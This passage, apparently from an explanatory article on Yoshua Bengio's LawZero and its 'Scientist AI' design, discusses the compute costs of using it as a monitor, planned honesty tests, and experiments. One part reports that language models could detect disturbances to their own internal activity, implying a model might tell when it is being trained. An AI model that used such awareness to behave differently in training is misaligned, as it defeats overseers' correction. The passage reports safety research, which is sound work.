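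Cost and timing are further obstacles. Bengio agreed that using Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable model would roughly double the computing power needed. An agent version would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford. The mathematical argument also requires training a new model from scratch. LawZero therefore plans to start with two cheaper tests. It would train small models, with fewer than about ten billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether it becomes more honest without losing ability. Fine-tuning might produce a useful guardrail sooner, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply to it.

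Wiblin's last challenge was that patching current systems might deserve priority over developing a better design. If patching could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would be four times as valuable as using a better design to reduce the risk from 10% to zero. Bengio thinks people should do both, since developing the better design costs only a fraction of what companies already spend.

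The published experiments provide little evidence about whether the full design works. The exploding game tested the cautious guardrail with exact posteriors over a small set of hypotheses. LawZero's research page describes another experiment, in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect and locate artificial disturbances to their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because similar disturbances occur in some training methods, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. But the experiment used ordinary language models, so it did not test the full design. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that in LawZero's early work, even slight fine-tuning lowered most open-weight models' benchmark scores, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. This makes it harder to tell whether training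 for honesty has reduced a model's real ability.
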